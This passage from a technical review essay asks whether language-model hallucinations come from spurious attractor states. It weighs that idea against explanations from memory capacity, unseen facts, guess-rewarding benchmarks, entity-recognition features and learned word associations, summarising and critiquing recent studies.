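The first candidate for a repeated update is the passage through the layers, although each layer has different weights. In 2023, Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues studied an idealised transformer that has no MLP layers and uses the same attention weights in every layer. Its tokens are points on a sphere, and each moves towards a weighted average of all the points, in which nearby points count for more. The points gather into clusters. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, nearly every starting arrangement ends with all the points in one place, which makes the tokens indistinguishable. The tokens do converge, but where they meet depends on where the prompt's tokens started. The clusters are a product of the context, and nothing in the theory links them to facts in the weights.

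Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, let the stable state change from layer to layer. They average a model's vectors at each layer over 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello", and define a "hallucination basin" as the region around that average. They prove that if every layer in a block multiplies a vector's distance from the average by at most $\alpha<1$, a vector that enters the region is trapped, and after $k$ layers its distance is at most $\alpha^k$ times the region's radius. With $\alpha=0.9$, this limit falls to about 35% of the radius after ten layers. They assume the contraction rather than prove it, and add that it can hold only in some regions, because contraction everywhere would erase the differences between prompts.

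In their experiments, vectors for true and false answers were easier to separate on short factual questions than on summaries or common misconceptions. Pushing the vectors of true answers towards the basin made false answers more likely. However, moving a vector towards an average also removes information about the question, which would cause errors even without an attractor. By definition, all vectors in such a basin lead to the same output probabilities, whatever the prompt. This fits vague, generic answers better than specific wrong ones, such as "Vientiane" for the capital of Myanmar.

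Token-by-token generation is a better candidate in one respect, since the weights stay the same at every step. But each step lengthens the text, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and "attractor" must mean something looser, such as a set of texts that the model does not leave. A model that has written "Yangon" will probably go on to describe Yangon because that word is now part of its input, but any model trained to continue text coherently would do the same. In a short factual answer, the mistake is also often in the first word, before the model has written anything it could repeat.

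*Looped* models really do repeat an update. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes one in which the first few layers encode the prompt as $e$, and a core with fixed weights then runs a variable number of times on a state $s$ that starts as random noise:

$$s_{i+1}=\text{core}(e,s_i)$$

The final layers turn the last state into a prediction. Because the core receives $e$ on every pass, its fixed points depend on the prompt. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that if a loop receives the prompt only as its starting state, as a Hopfield network receives its cue, it has only isolated fixed points for almost all settings of the weights. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the states of looped language models approach fixed points as the number of passes grows.

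Such a loop can settle on a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examines a looped network that solves Sudoku puzzles. The network solved 55% of a set of very hard puzzles, and in some of its failures the state converged to a fixed point that was not the solution. Ren and Liu interpret these fixed points as local minima in the number of rule violations. They raised accuracy to 96.9% by adding easier puzzles to the training data, varying the input and combining several versions of the network. We would expect this improvement if different starting points can lead to different basins.

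The network's correct solutions were not always stable. On puzzles missing only a row or a single cell, it kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time until Ren and Liu changed its training. The false states are failed attempts to solve a problem, and the experiments do not show that these states blend stored items. Standard language models, including those in the studies of confabulation below, do not have such a loop.

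### Whether stored facts are stable states

Stored texts can be stable states in a *diffusion language model*, which starts from random or damaged text and replaces tokens over many steps. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, show why this does not require an energy function. In a simplified network of ±1 units, they train each unit to be predictable from the others. Each training pattern $x$ then changes the weight between units $l$ and $m$ in proportion to

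$$x_l x_m\,[1-\tanh(M_l)]$$

where $M_l$ is the margin by which the network already gets unit $l$ right. The product $x_l x_m$ is Hebb's rule. The factor in brackets is 1 when the margin is zero and 0.04 when it is 2, so training concentrates on the units that are easiest to upset. This creates basins around the patterns, even with asymmetric weights.

Pham and colleagues then damaged texts and measured how many tokens real diffusion language models restored. Models trained on little data restored their training texts but altered unseen ones. With more data, the basins around training texts shrank and those around unseen texts grew, until the models restored both equally well. So a stable state that matches no training text can be an ordinary sentence rather than an error.

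*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for standard language models. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct about 1,600 invented entities, labelled E000000 to E001599, each with a random five-digit code. They stored the codes in small adapters on the query and key matrices, the value matrices, the MLP layers, or all of these. They trained some adapters on a single wording of the question and others on 53 wordings.

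Adapters trained on one wording recalled every tested code in that wording, but none when the question was reworded. The table shows the other results as percentages. "Reads" means the model can copy an unfamiliar entity's code from the prompt while the adapter is active.

| Adapter in | One wording: reads | 53 wordings: recalls | 53 wordings: reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 99.5 | 12 | 95 |
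| Values | 92 | 53 | 53 |
| MLP layers | 39 | 100 | 0 |
| All of these | 30 | 100 | 0 |

The MLP adapters that reliably recalled codes left the model unable to read codes from its prompt, a failure Liang and colleagues call *context deafness*. They conclude that the MLP layers hold the basins and that queries and keys steer the model towards one of them. MLP adapters learned the 1,600 codes in about a quarter of the steps that query and key adapters needed. But if the MLP layers were a linear memory, in which a reworded question produces a different key, the results would be much the same.

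Liang and colleagues tested whether the components follow an energy gradient by computing their *Jacobians*. A Jacobian $J$ is a matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ gives the effect of a small change in input coordinate $j$ on output coordinate $i$. If a component follows an energy gradient, its Jacobian is symmetric and the correlation between $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ is 1. The correlation was about 0.59 for the value part of attention and about 0 for queries and keys.

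In the MLP layers, the symmetric part of the Jacobian was the largest by a factor of 25 in squared size. Liang and colleagues take this as confirmation that these layers create the basins. But a large symmetric part doesn't confirm this, because a symmetric matrix can push vectors apart as strongly as it can pull them together. A correlation of 0.59 is also well short of the symmetry that Hopfield's proof requires.

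Another experiment added random noise to the input vectors. The MLP adapter trained on 53 wordings made no errors when the noise in each coordinate was 0.5% of the vector's length, or about 23% in total over 2,048 coordinates. With four times as much noise, nearly every answer was wrong. The stored codes therefore tolerate some damage to the cue, but so does a linear memory, as long as the right answer keeps the highest score.

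### When the context contradicts the weights

Liang and colleagues also gave the model prompts containing a different code from the one it had learned. With adapters trained on one wording, the model never produced the learned code. It usually copied the code from the prompt if the adapter was in the attention matrices. With an MLP adapter, it sometimes copied four digits and changed the last, writing 98259 for 98255.

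After training on 53 wordings, the model failed in a different way. Its first digit matched the learned code about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit the match rate was close to chance. Its output probabilities stayed just as concentrated throughout, so their concentration did not reveal the errors.

The model can write a code that is in neither source, even though each contains a complete code. These errors come from interference and look like blends. But each digit becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest without the model settling into a stable state. Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between the learned code and the prompt, and do not propose a third stable state between them.

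### Blends that coexist with stored patterns

Interference can create extra stable states without destroying the stored ones. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, replaced the exponential in the modern Hopfield energy with a function that falls to zero at a fixed distance:

$$E(x)=-\frac1\beta\log\Big(\epsilon+\sum_{\mu}\max\big(0,\;1-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|x-x^{\mu}\|^2\big)\Big)$$

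Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the energy finite. Each stored pattern $x^\mu$ affects the energy only within a radius of $\sqrt{2/\beta}$. Where several of these regions overlap, the energy can have an additional minimum at the average of their patterns.

Suppose the stored patterns are the numbers 0 and 1 and the radius is 0.8. At 0, only the first pattern is in range, and the sum is 1. At 0.5, both are in range, and the sum is $2(1-0.25/0.64)=1.22$. Between these points, the sum dips to 0.94. The energy falls as the sum rises, so it has minima at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the blend at 0.5 has a lower energy than either stored pattern.

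In small simulations with random patterns, blends could outnumber stored patterns by orders of magnitude while more than 60% of the stored patterns remained retrievable. Hoover and colleagues also stored compressed versions of 40 photographs. All 40 remained retrievable, and the blends decoded into plausible but often blurry new images.

Hoover and colleagues say that with the usual softmax energy, blends form only when basins merge and the original patterns stop being minima, whereas in their own model blends coexist with the stored patterns. Part of this contrast comes from their definition, which requires every stored pattern to be an exact minimum, because a softmax memory's minima are always slightly displaced from the patterns. They also distinguish their blends from classical spurious memories, which they associate with overloading. But the mixtures in Hopfield's original network also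 coexist with stored patterns, and are stable only at light loads.

Hoover and colleagues compare their blends to hallucinations in language models, since both can look like plausible combinations of stored facts. They say the comparison requires imagining a model with an explicit energy function and a known set of stored facts. They did not test this analogy on a language model.

Image generators provide evidence from trained networks. An image diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many steps, so it does repeat an update, although the update changes with the noise level. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) sorts the generated images into three kinds. A *memorised* image is nearly identical to a training image. A *spurious* image is unlike any training image, but the model repeatedly produces near-copies of it. A *generalised* image resembles neither the training images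 nor the model's other output.

As the training set grows, memorised images become rarer and generalised ones more common, while spurious images appear mainly during the transition. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) illustrates this in two dimensions with a model trained on points from a circle. With two points, each has its own valley. With nine, new valleys appear where there is no training point, and with 1,000 the valleys merge into a ring. Pham also found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, sometimes produced the same image from four different noise patterns given the same prompt. These images may be spurious states, but the training set is too large and the test too small to be sure.

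*Memorization to Generalization* shows that a trained generator can have stable states that nobody stored, at least if it works by repeated denoising. The paper does not claim that these states are mixtures of training images.

### Unknown entities and missing basins

Liang and colleagues tested the link with confabulation by asking the model about entities outside the 1,600. The model declined to answer without an adapter, but produced a five-digit code with any of the adapters.

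They attribute confident answers about unknown entities to a missing basin, which is almost the reverse of a spurious attractor. In their account, an unknown entity has no stable state of its own, so its vector drifts, and the output layer turns whatever vector it receives into a confident answer.

Of 60 unknown entities, 31 ended up in the region of some stored entity, and 29 did not settle. The model answered more confidently for the 31. Entropy, which measures how widely the output probabilities are spread, averaged 0.16 bits per digit for them, compared with 0.44 for the other 29. Even for these 31, the attractor would be a stored item reached from the wrong cue, not a spurious one. In a separate analysis, only nine of 100 unknown entities moved towards a particular stored entity.

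The invented codes matched those of stored entities 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance, but only about 16% of those matches were with the nearest stored entity. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to the output layer's bias towards sequences from training. For instance, one adapter gave two unknown entities the same code, 95991. In a larger adapter, 80.5% of answers about unknown entities were codes stored for other entities. These answers are stored values given for the wrong key, whereas a spurious attractor would more typically produce codes that were never stored.

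To detect such answers, they measured how far a question's final vector $h(x)$ is from the nearest stored state:

$$\delta(x)=\min_i\|h(x)-m_i\|$$

Here $m_i$ is the average vector for entity $i$ over several wordings. For the adapter trained on many wordings, the mean distance was 22 for known entities, 35 for known entities in new wordings and 133 for unknown ones.

They compared this distance with entropy using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

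| Test | Distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 450 questions about invented entities | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| 196 ordinary questions, no adapter | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA, no adapter | 0.858 | 0.656 |

The model correctly answered 149 of the ordinary questions, which were about capitals, official languages and continents. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

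The perfect score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that correct answers lie in basins. Liang and colleagues built the stored states from the same 149 correct answers that they then scored, so each correct answer was close to an average that included its own fact, while no wrong answer had such an average. Almost any collection of vectors would pass this test.

Using only stored states from questions about capitals gave an AUROC of 0.171 for questions about languages, far worse than chance, and 0.528 for continents. On TruthfulQA it was 0.476. A small network that learned to predict the distance from questions about capitals scored 0.887 on languages and continents combined, compared with 0.670 for entropy. The vectors therefore contain some general information about whether an answer is right, but not necessarily in the form of basins.

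Another of their results suggests that recall does not depend on separate basins. The MLP adapter trained on one wording recalled the codes perfectly in that wording, but its distances separated known from unknown entities no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.434. With 50 entities instead of 1,600, the AUROC was 0.988.

Nor do confident errors require a stable state. On a set of trivia questions, Liang and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors but were confident in more of them. The share of wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1 rose from 0.3% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 21.2% in one with 14 billion. Entropy falls below this threshold when the top token's score leads the second by some amount $\Delta^*$. If the leads on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean $\bar\Delta$, the share of confident errors is

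$$C=e^{-\Delta^*/\bar\Delta}$$

For the larger model, $\Delta^*=4.75$ and $\bar\Delta=3.01$, which gives 21%. The calculation uses only the statistics of the output scores.

### One prompt with true and false answers

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for attractors in token-by-token generation by running 61 prompts 20 times each through one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with random sampling. For 27 of the prompts, the model answered correctly at least twice and incorrectly at least twice. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, it wrote "Naypyidaw" three times and "Yangon" 17 times.

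The true and false runs are identical until the model samples its first token, and nearly all diverge sharply right afterwards. Akarlar interprets this as an early commitment to one of two basins. The divergence would happen in any model that takes its own output as input, because the runs have different inputs after the first token.

In the main experiment, Akarlar tried to move runs from one supposed basin to the other by replacing a run's vector in one layer, at the first generated token, with the vector from another run of the same prompt. The model then continued generating. Akarlar ran 24 trials for each layer, spread over eight prompts. A vector from a false run turned 87.5% of true runs false at the most effective layer, and 68.5% on average over all 28 layers. A vector from a true run turned only 33.3% of false runs true at the most effective layer, and 16.0% on average. Akarlar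 concludes that the basin of false answers is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The asymmetry could instead reflect the model's low accuracy on these prompts. When Akarlar reran the eight prompts without replacing any vectors, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so about 90% were false or unclear. If replacing a vector merely disrupts a run and the model then answers as if starting over, most answers will be false in both directions of the experiment. The 87.5% therefore has to be compared with the share of false answers in fresh runs, which is presumably also high.

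Akarlar tested for simple disruption only in false runs, where a vector from an unrelated prompt led to a correct answer 12.5% of the time. The same control in true runs would show whether any disruption is enough to make them false. The eight prompts also seem to have been unusually difficult. Across all 27 prompts with mixed results, Akarlar's counts come to 32% correct and 55% false.

The numbers are noisy as well. For the same layer and token, three parts of the study report correction rates of 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%, and the corruption rate is 87.5% in one part and 58.3% in another. The best correction rate was significantly above the 10.4% baseline ($p=0.025$), but the p-value was not adjusted for having tried 28 layers.

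A preliminary experiment comes closer to showing a restoring force. Akarlar found a direction in the model's vectors that indicates a false answer and removed it during generation. The signal returned within two or three steps, as it would if the removal had pushed the vector only a little way up the side of a valley. However, the model could also have recomputed the signal from the prompt and the words already written, which were still available to it.

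Akarlar also used the model's vector, taken before it wrote anything, to predict how often a prompt would produce false answers, with a correlation of 0.776. This correlation mostly reflects the type of prompt. It was $-0.05$ among prompts about fictitious people and things, and $-0.20$ among prompts with a false premise.

### Energy in attention and drift towards common associations

If attention retrieves true answers from deeper valleys, its Hopfield energy should be lower for them. *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention* reports a small effect in this direction. A 0.5-billion-parameter model processed 300 TruthfulQA questions, each paired once with a true answer and once with a false answer from the benchmark. The average energy was lower for the true answers, with a paired effect size of 0.27. If the differences follow a bell curve, the true answer had the lower energy in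 about 61% of pairs. A classifier using 15 energy features reached an AUROC of 0.66.

The result provides little evidence about spurious attractors. The model did not produce the false answers itself, and differences in wording between the paired answers could affect the energy. The energy also measures how well queries match keys in the context and does not describe facts stored in the weights.

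*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual pull towards common associations. Bhatia and colleagues compared the vector at the answer position with the vocabulary after each layer, in models with up to about a billion parameters. In one example, the word "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank. The vector was at first closest to words about rivers, but in later layers it moved towards words about finance, and the model gave the wrong answer. They attribute such errors to words that often occurred together in training.

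Part of a prompt can also pull a model toward a false answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces errors to short sequences of words that outweigh the rest of the question because they are strongly associated with a false answer. In one case, GPT-4o relied on a shorter sequence that was more common in its training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) strengthened misleading correlations in synthetic training data, and models became confident in the false answers those correlations suggested. Detection methods that use a model's internal vectors failed to flag these errors. Such correlations also undermined detection in larger models, including GPT-5.

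A linear memory would drift in this way even though it has no stable states. Suppose training stored a rare fact with a strength of 0.3 and a related common fact with a strength of 1, and their keys have a dot product of 0.4. If the values are orthogonal, even a perfect cue for the rare fact gives its answer a score of 0.3 and the common fact's answer 0.4, so the memory returns the common fact's answer. Distinguishing this from an attractor would require varying the cue gradually and checking whether the internal state shifts with it.

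## Explanations of confabulation without attractors

A model can confabulate without settling into a stable state. It may lack the memory capacity to distinguish facts from falsehoods, or the fact may have been missing from its training data. A familiar name may also trigger an answer even when the model hasn't stored the relevant fact, or a misleading association may lead to the wrong answer. Several of these causes can contribute to the same error.

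### Too little memory to reject false claims

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat factual knowledge as *membership testing*. Out of very many plausible claims, such as "Vientiane is the capital of Myanmar", only $n$ are true. The true claims are selected at random, so no rule can pick them out. The model sees every true claim in training and then scores any claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true.

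Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores for facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution for non-facts. Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among the claims, the model needs about

$$n\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)=\sum_x\mu_K(x)\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

bits of memory, and that a suitable memory can work with this amount. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is large when non-facts rarely get the scores that facts get.

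Programmers use a similar device, the Bloom filter, to check whether an item is on a list. It gives a score of 1 to every item on the list and, by mistake, to a small share $\varepsilon$ of all other items. The sum then has a single term, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore takes at least $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits per fact, however long the facts are. Each further bit per fact halves the rate, but rejecting every falsehood takes many more bits. For 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, it takes about 58 bits per string, and this number grows without limit as the number of possible claims increases.

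A false-positive rate of 1% can still lead to frequent errors when a question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of an invented person. If the filter accepts each of the 365 dates with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, it accepts at least one date 97% of the time. Reducing that 97% to below 1% would take about 15 bits per fact.

Guo and Li show that the best strategy for a model that is short of memory is to give all facts the same high score $x^*$, and to give $x^*$ to a share $q^*$ of the non-facts and 0 to the rest. This takes $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits per fact. The result assumes that the penalty for a score of $x$ is $-\ln x$ on a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ on a non-fact, as is usual in training. Under this penalty, the strategy is better than forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of everything.

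Intermediate scores would be wasteful. If no fact has a score of 0.5, that score distinguishes a false claim from the facts, so the model could lower it to 0 without using more memory. The remaining false claims have the same scores as facts, so any confidence threshold that removes them also removes those facts.

Forgetting some facts reduces false positives only a little, even if the model just has to accept or reject each claim. With 6.6 bits per fact, rejecting 10% of the true claims lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.4%.

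To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to distinguish the 15,145 strings from all others. Some of the other strings did score as high as the real ones, although the scores were more spread out than in the ideal solution. The score distributions contained about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the models' error rates. Giving the real strings more weight in training improved recall but also gave more false strings high scores.

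They then trained adapters for Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 13-digit numbers, either random or the ISBNs of real books. The information was 14% to 22% above the minimum in both cases, so whatever the model had learned about ISBNs gave it no clear advantage. These adapters stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 in the small transformers. A model with many parameters may therefore use little memory for a particular set of facts.

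In these experiments, the models learned from labelled falsehoods and scored complete claims. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and have to generate their answers, so the theorem does not directly give their rate of confabulation. It does predict different errors from those the attractor account predicts, because the false claims that a filter accepts are accidental matches and need not resemble any stored fact, whereas a spurious attractor is often a blend of several stored facts.

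### Memory for rules and half-remembered facts

General rules also take up memory. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide what a model retains from training into information about rules, information about individual facts, and a record of which examples it happened to see. If the model has $C$ bits in total, and the rules and the record take up at least $C_{\text{rule}}$ and $C_{\text{gen}}$, then perfect recall of $n$ facts implies a false-positive rate of at least

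$$2^{-(C-C_{\text{rule}}-C_{\text{gen}})/n}$$

With 6.6 million bits for a million facts, the limit is 1%. If rules take up a million of those bits, the limit doubles to 2%.

Xu and colleagues trained transformers on invented relations that combine like family ties. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They kept the number of training examples constant and raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. With more rules, more false claims scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring fact, though larger models were less affected. They did not measure how much memory the models used for rules, so competition for memory is only a plausible explanation.

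A model may also store a fact too imprecisely to recall it. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate this from ignorance of facts that were not in the training data. They consider $N$ questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to $M$ of them and stores what it learned in $B$ bits. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

$$\frac{M}{N}\,\delta^*\!\left(\frac BM\right)+\left(1-\frac MN\right)\left(1-\frac1K\right)$$

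where $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate with $r$ bits per fact. The first term covers the facts the model has seen, and the second covers guesses about the rest.

With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits per fact, so a model with 160 bits could store 48 facts perfectly. If it has seen 500 facts and guesses the other 452, it gets 81% of the 500 wrong. Spreading the 160 bits over all 500 facts can reduce this to 65%, so it is again better to store many facts unreliably than a few reliably. But the theorem requires the model to answer every question and does not cover its confidence, so it explains why the model gives wrong answers but not why it would be confident in them.

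Wang and colleagues trained adapters of different sizes on invented facts. Errors on the learned facts rose as the researchers added more facts, and larger adapters could hold more before errors rose. One model began to fail on reworded questions at a smaller number of facts than on direct questions. A linear associative memory with imperfect keys would behave similarly.

### Unseen facts and tests that reward guessing

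More memory does not help a model recall a fact that was missing from its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. They developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

One explanation starts from the premise that training on text makes a model roughly *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in the text. If the words "She was born on" are usually followed by a date, the model will usually write a date. If the training text doesn't include this person's birthday and all dates are equally likely, that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

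The general theorem compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose there are $|E|$ possible false statements, and a classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The test set is half true statements and half random false ones, so each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice its share of the test set. Calibration gives a similar bound for true statements that the classifier rejects. The model's rate of false statements is therefore at least about twice the classifier's error rate.

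To estimate how often a model will face facts it has not seen, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and each question has at least $|E|$ wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99% the error rate is at least

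$$s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples, but only 8% for a million.

This bound holds for any learning algorithm, even one with unlimited memory. Guo and Li instead assume that the model sees every fact but cannot store enough about them. Neither theorem covers facts that a model encodes but fails to recall.

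The bound applies to calibrated models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Proofs from computability theory show that every language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability, and proves that enough good training data, with a suitable learning algorithm, can make errors as improbable as one likes. The computability proofs therefore do not explain the errors that people encounter in practice.

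Kalai and colleagues argue that later training has not eliminated guessing because of how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini even though it made far more errors, with over three quarters of its answers wrong.

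Kalai and colleagues had four models from late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while a score that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

Models also declined to answer more often when the prompt stated a higher penalty for errors. The same weights can therefore produce either a confabulation or a refusal, depending on the instructions, as Kim and colleagues also found. But with a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models still scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question.

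These experiments show that accuracy scores penalize a method that reduces errors, but they do not show that such scores caused the models to guess. To test whether they did, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Sensitivity to instructions does not rule out attractors, because instructions are part of the cue and could move the model into a different basin.

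### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

A model can decline to answer only if something inside it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to search for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

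The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". They also distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues changed these signals while Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about a fictitious player, Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, so this was a strong intervention. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

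The unknown-entity feature also reduced the attention that attribute-extracting heads paid to the name, so it affects recall as well as refusal.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known entities suppress the refusal, which lets it answer questions about Michael Jordan. A name such as Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact, so the model makes one up.

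Later experiments also found a recognition signal, but their results differ on its effect. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), moving Gemma-4-12B's vectors one way along a familiarity direction made it decline every question about well-known entities, and moving them the other way made it decline none about unknown and invented ones. Moving them along a separate direction in a later layer suppressed refusals without changing familiarity. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share a commitment to decline and differ mainly in the final layers. A lack of familiarity may therefore be one of several inputs to a general mechanism for refusing.

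*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model represents that a name is unfamiliar but does not use this information to decline. One direction in the model perfectly separates real from invented entities, but it lowers the scores of words that begin a refusal. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about to repeat the start of the name instead of declining. The part of its vector unrelated to detection was typically about 12 times larger than the part that marked the entity as invented.

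Recognizing a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extends the experiments to other languages and finds that steering still works in Arabic, where the model wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. If this recognition mechanism causes many confabulations, they should be most common for moderately familiar names. Unknown names should lead to refusals and very familiar ones to correct answers, a pattern that the attractor account does not predict.

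### Words that point to the wrong answer

A faulty recognition signal can explain why a model answers, but not which false answer it gives. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* traces the choice to words in the prompt that often occurred with the false answer in training. These words form a *subsequence*, which keeps their order but can skip the words between them. The association between an output $o$ and an input subsequence $s$ is

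$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\text{ in the output}\mid s\text{ in the input})}{P(o\text{ in the output})}$$

If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up:

$$\log P(o\mid\text{prompt})=\log P(o)+\sum_s\Psi(o,s)$$

Suppose a right and a wrong answer are equally common overall. One phrase in the prompt makes the right answer 3 times as likely as usual and another makes it 4 times as likely, so together they make it 12 times as likely. If a third phrase makes the wrong answer 20 times as likely, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

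In one example, a model has to name a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". It names Elton John, who was not born there, instead of Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer "never watched the Lion King" makes Elton John even more probable, because he wrote songs for that film. As in context hijacking, the word "never" does not cancel the association.

The paper proves that a transformer can represent a prompt as a sum of nearly orthogonal vectors, one for each subsequence. A matrix in the last layer then maps each vector to scores for possible next tokens. This explanation therefore also describes an associative memory, a linear one with word combinations as its keys.

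To find which words in a prompt led to a false output, the researchers replaced random parts of the prompt with similar tokens and searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with that output. When the subsequence contained half of the prompt's tokens, inserting it into new texts reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for subsequences found by the best alternative method. In another example, GPT-4o wrongly identified the paper at a web address as the one that introduced the Adam optimizer, and fragments of the address produced the same error in unrelated text.

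They also searched the roughly 400 million documents used to train the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo. For each error, they calculated the share of documents containing the trigger words that also contained the false answer. This share correlated with how reliably the words reproduced the error (0.72). The correlation supports learned co-occurrence as a cause, although appearing in the same document is a loose measure of association.

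The association account predicts that changing a few trigger words will remove an error, while changing many other words will not. An error could therefore survive the replacement of half the prompt without lying in a wide basin of attraction. If the error is an attractor, its survival depends on how far the change moves the model's internal state. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare changes that move the state equally far but affect different words.

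### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations are compatible with associative memory in general. The limits on memory apply to any store, and the argument about unseen facts would hold even for a perfect lookup table. The recognition mechanism controls whether the model answers, so it can work with any store that returns something for an unfamiliar cue, such as a linear memory.

A linear memory differs from Guo and Li's ideal one because its scores for wrong answers form a bell curve with many intermediate values. Later layers could push these scores towards the extremes, so researchers would have to measure them at the layer that retrieves the fact as well as in the final output.

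The explanations also predict different results when researchers change one part of the system:

| Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Store the same facts with more bits per fact | Limited memory: false answers become rarer, by half for each extra bit |
| Add a missing fact to the training data several times | Unseen facts: errors about that fact disappear, but others remain |
| Weaken the recognition signal for a name | Faulty recognition: the model declines instead of confabulating |
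| Replace only the trigger words | Learned association: the false answer loses its advantage |
| Push the internal state slightly away from a false answer | Attractor: the state returns without further help from the prompt |

Liang and colleagues' result shows why such tests are necessary. They attributed their model's invented codes to missing basins, but every training example had also taught the model to answer questions about such entities with a code, which could have disabled its tendency to refuse. Measuring the recognition signal before and after training would show whether the trained model classified unknown names as familiar, or still detected that they were unknown and answered anyway.

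## Editing a fact

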